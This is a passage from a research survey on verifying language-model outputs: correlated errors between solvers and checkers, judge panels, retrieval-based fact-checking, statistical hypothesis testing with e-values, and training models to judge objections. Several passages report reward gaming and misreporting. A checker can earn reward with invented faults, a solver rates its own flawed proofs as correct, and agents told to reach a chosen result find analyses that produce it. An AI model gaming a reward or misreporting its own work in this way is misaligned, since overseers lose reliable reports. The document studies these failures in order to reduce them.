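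Low confidence can help find errors that a model and its checker both miss. In one comparison, about 10% of the claims that two probes both accepted were false, compared with 23% of the tenth of those claims that the probes were least sure about. But a more accurate probe was better at finding shared errors than a detector trained specifically to find them.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

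If two models give different wrong answers, such as Chicago and Denver, the disagreement would still alert someone to the problem. It is more dangerous when both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often this happens on multiple-choice questions.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong choices |
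|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers include some wrong options that are more plausible than others. But a checker will often choose those same options, so the high agreement is still a problem for checking.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two very good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Models also stop missing easy questions as they improve, and the questions they still miss may mislead all of them.

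Models sold under different brand names may be the same underlying model. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading models gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They also gave more accurate models too little credit, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

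### Bringing in an outside reviewer

Multiple-choice questions are some distance from reviewing a document or a program. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, returned to the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, from the earlier tests of fresh sessions. This time three outside models also reviewed them. The table gives their F1 scores:

| Reviewer | Saw only the work | Also saw the original request |
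|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5.4, the best outside reviewer, was not significantly better than a fresh session of Claude, which had done the work. With only 30 pieces of work, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. The models may also have different strengths, since Claude scored higher on its own code and GPT-5.4 scored much higher on documents.

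Outside review looks more useful when there are two reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But this may be because GPT-5.4 is the stronger reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's 85 also relies on Claude's best run, which found 56 errors alone, compared with 37 and 29 in its other two runs.

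In the same counts, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. If the two had missed errors independently, they would both have missed about 54 of the same ones, but they both missed 65. The correlation between their misses was 0.31, in the middle of the range that Gorbett and colleagues found with mass-mean probes. Some of this correlation must exist because certain errors are harder for any reviewer to notice.

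### Nine judges with the information of two

Adding more checkers brings less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli used a formula from survey research to convert *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

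effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise that above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391) unless the new judges make different errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar result for 17 models that answer questions about images, whose errors carried the information of fewer than three independent voters.

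Kohli's panel did little better than its best member on one set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%). The panel isn't useless, because picking the best judge in advance would require the correct answers. A bigger concern is that 9.1% of the judges' unanimous verdicts on the first set were wrong, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

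These figures are somewhat uncertain because people often disagreed about how to label the sentences, and a model may have had a defensible reason for choosing a less common label. But the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

As in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, model family was a poor predictor of independence. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

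### Questions that every model gets wrong

Any method that picks one of several models' answers, such as voting, fails when all the answers are wrong. If they are all wrong on a share β of questions, accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applied this limit to as many as 67 models from 21 providers.

| Task | Models | Best single model | Every model wrong | Upper limit |
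|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

These rates are rough, since the programming figure is based on five problems out of 63 and the mathematics figure on 17 out of 330. The 100% limit for the science questions is partly due to the multiple-choice format. With four options, at least one of 52 models will nearly always pick the right one, sometimes by luck. When Chen removed the options and had models write their answers, ten of 79 questions got no correct answer from any model.

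The correlation between pairs of models can't reveal β. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table shows who is wrong in two different cases:

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would get three questions right in case 1 and all four in case 2. The real models resembled case 1 more than their pairwise correlations suggested. On MATH-500, Chen estimated from those correlations that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of questions, less than half the true figure.

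A simple method may not reach a high limit. If the wrong models give the same answer in case 2, a majority vote gets only one question right. Chen also tried four ways of predicting which model to use for each question. On an easier mix of tasks, the best one achieved only 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. When models of unequal accuracy voted in groups of three on hard questions, they scored ten points lower on average than the best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. With models of similar accuracy, a group of different models beat repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

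The limit doesn't apply when a solver writes a new answer after an objection, but the models would still need to think of the right objection and judge it correctly.

### Why checking across families can still pay

Lu and colleagues found that checkers from another model family help most. This seems to conflict with the results of Gorbett and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from changing families, and of Song, who found no clear benefit.

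Some of the difference comes from the tasks. Lu and colleagues had checkers reason step by step about full solutions. On some of their tasks, such as Sudoku, a checker can work differently from the solver. Gorbett and colleagues turned reasoning off and used one-word verdicts and probes on claims that mostly test knowledge or reading, so their models had little chance to do more than judge the claim directly.

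Differences in accuracy may also explain some of this. Pairs from different families include strong checkers examining the work of weak solvers, which contains many errors to catch. Results also varied widely between the pairs that Lu and colleagues averaged together. They found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Family is only a rough guide to how differently two models work on the task, which is what matters.

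Changing the form of the work can also make errors differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. When models wrote two specifications in the same language and both were wrong, the two agreed 25.2% of the time on one set of problems and 10.1% on another. When the languages differed, agreement fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. The improvement is modest, but it doesn't require finding a model that misses different errors.

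A checker from a different model family also has to be accurate enough. Suppose a solver accepts 5% of false claims. If a checker from the same family accepts 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the solver's, both models accept 2.9% of the false claims. If a checker from another family has a lower correlation of 0.26 but accepts 20% of false claims, the shared errors rise to 3.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been such a case in Song's experiment. It came from a different company than the model that produced the work, but scored slightly lower than a fresh session of that model. Testing candidate checkers on a sample of the solver's known errors is a better way to choose one than relying on the company name.

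## How much do outside evidence and runnable tests add?

A document or a program's output doesn't depend on what a model learned in training, so it can expose an error that a solver and every available checker would repeat. But a model usually decides what to look up or run and what the result means, and it can get either wrong.

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) had models judge 3,578 political and financial claims as true or false. The claims came from posts on X and from the public notes users added to correct or explain those posts. Each score is the average of the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false ones.

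| Model | From memory | From memory, with reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Calling every claim true would score about 39, so GPT-5-nano's quick answers were nearly worthless. Search beat the better of the two memory scores by 10 to 21 points. These claims suit search especially well because many concern recent events and the articles the notes relied on are often online.

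Documents help less with well-known facts. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), documents raised the score of Phi-4-mini, a small model, from 63 to 78 on claims about obscure subjects, but barely changed its score on simple claims about cities (96 and 95).

### Searching again with the draft answer

Earlier systems such as RARR (2023) and CRITIC (2024) used search results or other tools to revise faulty claims in a draft. Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, focus on what to search for once a draft exists. One of their questions is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018.

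1. The system searches the web for the question, and a model writes a short answer from up to five snippets of text. The draft answer is "Collin Roesler", which is wrong.
2. The system searches again with the question, with the question plus "Collin Roesler", and with the name alone. It adds the new snippets to the old ones.
3. The model reads all the evidence and either keeps the draft or replaces it. It should replace the draft only if the evidence strongly supports another answer, and it must quote a snippet. Here a list of winners gives Annick Bricaud for 2018, so the model switches.
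4. A simple program checks the replacement. It rejects an answer that doesn't overlap with the quoted snippet, for example, or an answer to a "when" question that contains no date. After a rejection, the draft stands.

The first search can miss contrary evidence because a search engine looks for pages on the right topic, and many pages about an award don't settle who won it in a given year. The draft answer turns the broad question into a specific claim to test. A page that mentions both the award and Roesler is more likely to be a list of winners or a biography, either of which could show that Roesler didn't win in 2018. But a search that includes a wrong answer can also find pages that repeat it.

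Huang and Deng tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. Claude changed 5.6% of its answers. Of these changes, 180 made a wrong answer right, 8 made a right answer wrong, and the rest did not affect the score. The method therefore corrected about 11% of Claude's wrong answers and made about 0.3% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, it would improve the accuracy of any model that was right less than about 97% of the time. The equivalent threshold for chain-of-verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 84%.

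In the harmful cases, the second search usually found a true fact about something slightly different. The model correctly answered that President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed appointed a chief justice of India in 1977, but switched to Indira Gandhi after reading about the government behind the appointment. It also replaced a town's founding date with the date the town became a municipality. Chain-of-verification's false alarm about the secession and annexation of Texas was the same kind of mistake.

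It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from putting the draft in the query. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, a second search with the original question alone scored exactly the same as the full method with both models. But HotpotQA was a poor test of this, because each question came with its own small set of paragraphs and the first search could keep up to ten of them, so there may have been little left to find. Simply asking the model to reconsider produced most of the gain on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, Huang and Deng compared the method only with a single search, so an ordinary search that collected more snippets might have closed part of the gap.

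### Checking 1,920 answers about heart disease

A long answer contains many claims, and each needs its own check. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested claim-by-claim checking on 160 questions about four sets of European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, and GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into single claims. For each general medical claim, a search retrieved five passages from the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims and the checking started again, for up to three rounds of correction. Running every question three times with each of four search methods produced 1,920 final answers.

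The checker refuted 606 claims on the first pass. The researchers compared every one with the guidelines by hand, and a practicing internist reviewed all the claims they had labeled as hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline, so it is a hallucination | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 |
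| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the refuted claims were hallucinations. The 284 hallucinations included only 59 different errors, because all four searches checked the same first answer and some errors recurred between runs. Two thirds of the 59 were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or a recommendation that was too strong.

After correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained genuine errors, 49 in total. These counts are too low because they include only claims that the checker was still refuting at the end. To estimate what the checker had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample gives an error rate of 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain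 about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers.

Corrections introduced 17 of those 49 errors. When the checker refutes a correct claim, the solver has to satisfy a false objection. The checker wrongly refuted 75 different claims that agreed with the guidelines, and 15 of them were wrong after rewriting. So a solver can still give in to false objections when the checker uses documents, and a quoted passage may make those objections more convincing.

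The study didn't test a checker that worked from memory, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the documents.

### Two checkers misled by the same passages

Masimov and colleagues also gave the 606 refuted claims, with the same passages, to a second checker, GPT-5.4, which also refuted 383 of the claims. The audit had labeled 234 of these 383 as hallucinations, but it found that another 113 agreed with the guideline and that both checkers were wrong about them.

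The second opinion was still useful. Hallucinations made up 47% of all refuted claims, 61% of those that both checkers refuted, and 22% of those that only the first refuted. But nearly three in ten joint refutations were mistakes. The checkers weren't independent, because they followed the same instructions and read the same five passages. If the search returned a rule for a different group of patients, both could mistake it for a contradiction. Giving checkers the same documents can therefore introduce new shared errors, even though it reduces those that come from shared memory.

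Some of the 113 cases could also be mistakes in the audit. The internist confirmed the labels for hallucinations, but the researchers don't report a similar review of the claims they labeled as checker errors.

### Feeding test results back to the solver

When a doubt concerns a program, running it leaves less to interpret than reading a passage does. Counterexamples and the perfect checkers used for planning puzzles have this advantage too. But a reliable result may not help the solver much. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested this with three very small models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts at a programming problem had all failed. Each model got four more attempts under each condition:

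| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

The facts and the generic advice had the same layout and number of points, so this is fairly direct evidence that specific, checked faults are more useful than general warnings. However, the facts only made up for the harm done by showing the model its failed program, and fresh attempts solved just as many cases. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of test results.

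Tests are less trustworthy when the model solving the problem writes them, because it also supplies the expected output. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, gave models 500 real software problems. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it did so on over 90% of problems, up from 2%. It solved 359 problems both with and without the request. With it, the model solved 27 problems it had otherwise failed, failed 27 it had otherwise solved, and produced 20% more text. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 304 problems instead of 317, a drop that could be due to chance, and read about half as much text. The experiment suggests that new tests written by the model solving the problem added little. It doesn't show that running tests is useless, because the models could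 still run each project's existing tests.

### Testing the consequences of a hypothesis

A single document or program run can't settle a claim such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signaling protein in the immune system. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests such claims on existing data.

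First, a model derives something that should be true of the data if the hypothesis is true. For instance, if ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, tissues with more ZAP70 activity might also have more activity in genes related to interleukin-2. The model gets only the names and descriptions of the available data, so it can't choose a test based on the result. The system then uses a second prompt to score the test's relevance to the hypothesis, and discards the test if the score is too low. Another model writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

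Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, that there is no relationship, rather than the original hypothesis. It keeps running tests until the evidence against the null is strong enough to accept the original hypothesis, or until it reaches a limit. If the evidence is still too weak, it reports the original hypothesis as false, even though failing to find a relationship doesn't show that there is none.

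Repeated testing makes false acceptance more likely. Suppose someone runs five independent tests and accepts the hypothesis if any p-value is below 0.1. If there is no relationship, this will still happen 41% of the time. POPPER avoids the problem by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is:

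*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The published ZAP70 example fits κ = ½, which gives *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*). POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. With α = 10%, the product must reach 10.

| Test of the ZAP70 hypothesis | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
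| ZAP70 interacts physically with related proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity of ZAP70 and related genes varies together across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Rare variants of ZAP70 are linked to related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

The paper gives a final product of 30.78, half of what the formula gives here. Another test that also counted as 0.5, but whose p-value isn't shown, would explain the difference. Both products are well above 10.

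Multiplying e-values works like betting. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so gamblers average no more than $1 at the end. At most one in ten can therefore reach $10, or the average would exceed $1. This remains true if they choose each bet after seeing the earlier results and stop whenever they like.

### POPPER's error rates and power

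Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DiscoveryBench, which contains 86 hypotheses from published research, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroyed any real relationship. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, which should be at most about 10%, followed by the power, the share of true hypotheses the method accepted.

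| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 63.8% | 8.2%, 58.0% | 8.5%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 61.0% | 34.0%, 89.7% | 30.0%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1%, 74.1% | 26.4%, 80.0% | 17.3%, 65.0% |
| Writing an analysis, then reviewing and refining it | 11.7%, 47.6% | 10.0%, 18.3% | 6.7%, 6.7% |

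POPPER kept false acceptances near the target while accepting about six in ten true hypotheses. In a small comparison, nine specialists had similar error rates and power but took almost ten times as long. However, POPPER's results depend heavily on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, because the statistical guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid.

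False hypotheses may also be easier to reject on shuffled data than on real data. In real data, a gene that doesn't regulate interleukin-2 may be active in the same cells as genes that do, so a correlation test could appear to support the false claim that it does.

A method with a false acceptance rate below 10% can still accept more false hypotheses than true ones. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a method with 58% power and an 8% false acceptance rate will accept 29 true hypotheses and 76 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest using the same e-values to limit the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-values to that problem in experiments where one model looks for patterns in another model's behavior.

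### What outside checks can't settle

An outside check can settle only the doubts that somebody raises. The cardiology system checked the claims in an answer, so it had no claim to look up if the answer left out an important warning. CounterRefine similarly tests the draft answer but not whether the question rests on a false assumption.

Outside evidence can also make a checker less accurate if the checker relies on irrelevant text instead of good knowledge. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two Llama 3.1 models judge climate claims from social media. The models were less accurate when they also saw scientific abstracts found by an automatic search than when they saw only the claim. Replacing the search results with evidence that people had selected raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model.

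Models may fail to use even good evidence. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) documents this in models with search tools, using facts that changed after the models were trained. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy also depended on how the prompt presented the evidence.

A test can run without errors and still be irrelevant to the claim. POPPER wrongly accepted that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2 after a highly significant result about RAB39A's activity in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2. The relevance check had approved a reasonable plan, but the analysis tested something else. The plans can be flawed too. Human reviewers found that 77% of a sample of proposed tests followed strongly from the hypothesis, compared with about 85% according to the relevance check.

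The p-value itself may be wrong, in which case an e-value calculated from it carries no guarantee. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a dataset and a question and let them choose the statistical test. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 58% of its attempts, but in only 31% did it both reach the right conclusion and report a p-value close to the correct one. In one example, it detected a few extreme data points, used a method that such points can distort, and reported a relationship that a more suitable test didn't support.

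A model told to reach a particular result can often find a defensible analysis that gives it. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to show no link in the same health survey. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. The results conflict less than these p-values suggest, because the first agent's estimate lies within the second's margin of error. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link, but a checker that considered only statistical significance would have counted it as a failed test. Fa and Culjak argue that reanalyzing existing data, which is all POPPER has done so far, can't replace new experiments designed to tell rival explanations apart.

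## Can models be trained to raise objections and judge them fairly?

A model with good evidence still has to decide whether an objection justifies changing its answer. Better prompts have only partly improved these decisions, so several research teams have tried to improve them through training.

### Self-Disagreement in three turns

Abbasloo and Cheng began by measuring how two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, respond to objections. The models answered 327 questions, and 17 challengers argued against their answers. Most challengers were other models, from small open ones to commercial ones such as GPT-5.5. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. A model that gave in to every objection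 would score 100% in the second case, so high scores there alone don't show open-mindedness.

The Self-Disagreement method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to judge objections to its own answers. Each exchange follows the three turns of self-refutation: an answer, an objection to it, and a ruling followed by a final answer. The model gets 1 point for a right first answer and 0.4 for correctly ruling on whether the objection's answer is right. It gets 1 point for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. The model writes the objection without knowing the right answer. It gets no points for the objection, because a model rewarded for winning the argument could learn to write objections that are easy to dismiss.

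The model loses half a point for capitulation and half a point for stubbornness. If its first answer is right and the objection is wrong, it earns 2.4 points for rejecting the objection but only 0.5 for accepting it. If the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, it earns 1.4 points for accepting and loses 0.5 for refusing. The right decision is worth 1.9 points more in both cases, so the rewards don't favor either habit. A penalty for capitulation alone would give the model an extra reason to keep its answer whatever the objection. Abbasloo and Cheng cite earlier research on persuasion in which training a model only to resist, or only to accept, overcorrected.

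### Firmer answers, and more stubborn ones

They compared Self-Disagreement with two other kinds of training on the same questions. Accuracy-only training rewards a single answer, with no second look. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer, tells it that there might be an error, and has it answer again. In the second half of SCoRe's training, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 10 points, and spoiling a right one costs 10. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model ended on the right answer:

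| Training | Qwen, wrong objection to a right answer | Qwen, right objection to a wrong answer | Gemma, wrong objection to a right answer | Gemma, right objection to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 84.1 | 25.1 | 93.2 |
| Accuracy only | 50.0 | 83.6 | 21.1 | 92.8 |
| SCoRe | 49.1 | 86.1 | 28.9 | 90.2 |
| Self-Disagreement | 88.9 | 53.3 | 89.5 | 55.4 |

Accuracy-only training and SCoRe barely changed how the models handled objections. Self-Disagreement made them much better at keeping correct answers, but they now stayed wrong in almost half the cases where the objection was correct.

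Training made Qwen 35.6 points more likely to keep a right answer after a wrong objection, but 30.8 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after a right one. Whether it helps overall depends on how common each kind of objection is, which varies with who is objecting. For Qwen, training helps if right objections to wrong answers are less than 1.16 times as common as wrong objections to right answers. In these tests they were less than half as common. The threshold for Gemma is about 1.7.

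Self-Disagreement training can make the final answers worse when a weak solver is paired with a much better checker. When GPT-5.6 Sol challenged untrained Gemma, Sol's answers were right about 76% of the time and Gemma's own first answers about 40%. Untrained Gemma mostly gave in and ended up right 76.3% of the time, while trained Gemma ended up right only 72.3% of the time. This was the only one of 32 comparisons in which the training lowered final accuracy.

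A model could also score better in most of these tests by changing its answer less often. To test for this, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained models the same first answers and objections, then averaged how often each model kept a correct answer and how often it accepted a correct objection. A model that always accepts the objection would score 50%, as would one that never does. Self-Disagreement raised Qwen's average from 68.7% to 73.8% and Gemma's from 59.0% to 76.2%. Both models therefore got better at judging objections, though most of the change in Qwen was a shift towards keeping its first answer.

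Instructions helped much less. When Abbasloo and Cheng told untrained Qwen to keep its first answer unless the objection proved it wrong beyond doubt, it kept 59.5% of its right answers, up from 53.4%.

Developers can also adjust the penalties to change how readily a model gives up its answer. In the same test, quadrupling the penalty for stubbornness raised the share of right objections Qwen accepted from 58.3% to 64.8%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 89.4% to 84.1%. The average of the two rates hardly changed. Equal penalties are therefore a reasonable starting point, but they don't make the two errors equally common.

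### How much the model's own objections add

Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the models on nine public benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. Here each model faced only its own objection. These are the average percentages of right answers:

| Training | Qwen, first answer | Qwen, after its own objection | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, after its own objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
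| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Accuracy only | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-Disagreement produced the best final answers for both models, which scored 5.9 and 17.9 points higher than with no training. Some of this improvement came from better first answers.

The benefit of Self-Disagreement looks smaller when first and final answers are compared. The untrained models lost 3.3 and 7.1 points after arguing against themselves, while the trained models gained 0.3 and 0.9. Training removed the harm from self-refutation, but using the trained model's first answer and skipping the objection would lose less than a point. SCoRe-trained models also did worse after an objection, but SCoRe is designed for models reviewing their answers without an opposing argument.

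Objections from a stronger model were more useful. In another test, Qwen's first answers were right about 53% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash argued against all of them and reached the right answer 36% of the time. Trained Qwen's final answers, which drew on both, were right 66.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for untrained Qwen. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the challenger, trained Qwen reached 55.5%. Asking Gemini the question directly might have worked better than any of these, since the prompt made it dispute even correct answers.

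Abbasloo and Cheng compared specific objections with general criticism by replacing Qwen's objections during training with a fixed passage that mentioned loose framing and a possible oversight but no specific fault. The benchmark gain fell from 5.9 points to 2.7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity, because the passage proposed no answer and the grader always counted it as wrong, so the model also got no practice in accepting good objections. Using objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gave a gain of 5.1 points, no better than using the model's own.

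When both the first answer and the objection were wrong, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time. Abbasloo and Cheng tried the method on six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. That model rarely gave in even before training, and its accuracy after an objection rose only from 71.1% to 73.4%, so large current models may have less to gain. The rewards also require an answer that a program can match exactly, which rules out most summaries, legal arguments and advice.

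### Learning when to decline

Reasoning models seem to pick up some self-correction from training examples that contain it. VeriFY, the method in *Do I Really Know?*, builds such examples for factual questions, using a procedure much like chain-of-verification:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a verification question about the answer.
3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer.
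4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and its reply in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. Otherwise, it ends with the model declining to answer.

After training on these examples, the model writes all of the steps itself. It can withhold a doubtful answer, but the method doesn't teach it to supply a better one.

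The training examples include false answers, which a model could learn as facts. The researchers therefore show the model these answers but don't train it to reproduce them, so it can learn to reject a false answer without learning to write it. They also discard examples in which a wrong answer survived the check. This avoids teaching the model to approve errors, but self-checking can't catch errors of this kind, and they will still occur in use.

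The table gives Gemma-2 9B's results on TriviaQA as percentages of all questions. A refusal counts as needless if the untrained model had answered the question correctly.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Needless refusals | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.0 | 22.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training to decline questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| Sampling several answers and declining if they disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
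| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers while losing few right ones. It only slightly outperformed sampling, but it doesn't need several complete answers to each question. The advantage was much larger for Qwen2.5-3B, which gave right answers to 14.8% of questions with sampling and 52.2% with VeriFY. The researchers think small models are bad at judging whether several answers agree.

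According to the paper's abstract, VeriFY reduced hallucinations by 9.7% to 53.3% and recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Both changes were larger in the paper's TriviaQA results. Across eight models, the version of VeriFY in the table reduced wrong answers by 34% to 76%, and the models declined about 6% to 15% of the questions they should have been able to answer.

Compared with training on whole examples, excluding only the false steps increased right answers for all eight models but also increased wrong answers for five. Excluding these steps seems to have kept some false facts out of training, but also to have made models more willing to answer in general, which the researchers may not have intended.

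A model also needs training examples built from its own knowledge. When the researchers trained Gemma-2 9B on examples from a Qwen model, Gemma declined only 1.5% of questions. Examples from another model teach a model to doubt what the other model didn't know, which may overlap little with its own gaps.

### Checking whether reported faults are real

A mathematical proof has no single right text for a program to match. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a checker to list the faults in each proof and predict the score, with this reward:

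1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A checker that sees a flawed proof can get the full reward by predicting the right score, even if the faults it lists are invented. Poorly chosen rewards for counterexamples can also encourage bad guesses.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also rated some of the checker's fault lists, and Shao and colleagues trained a second checker on these ratings to judge whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the predicted score. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's rating, so a correct score backed by invented faults received little reward.

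The average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the first checker may have learned partly to write lists that the second rates highly.

The solver had a problem of its own. When it wrote a proof and reviewed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the checker could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to:

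0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-review score

The self-review score is high only if the solver predicts its proof's score accurately and lists real faults. A solver that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect receives no reward, while one that lists its real faults receives up to 0.24. If it fixes those faults and reviews the correct proof accurately, it receives 1.

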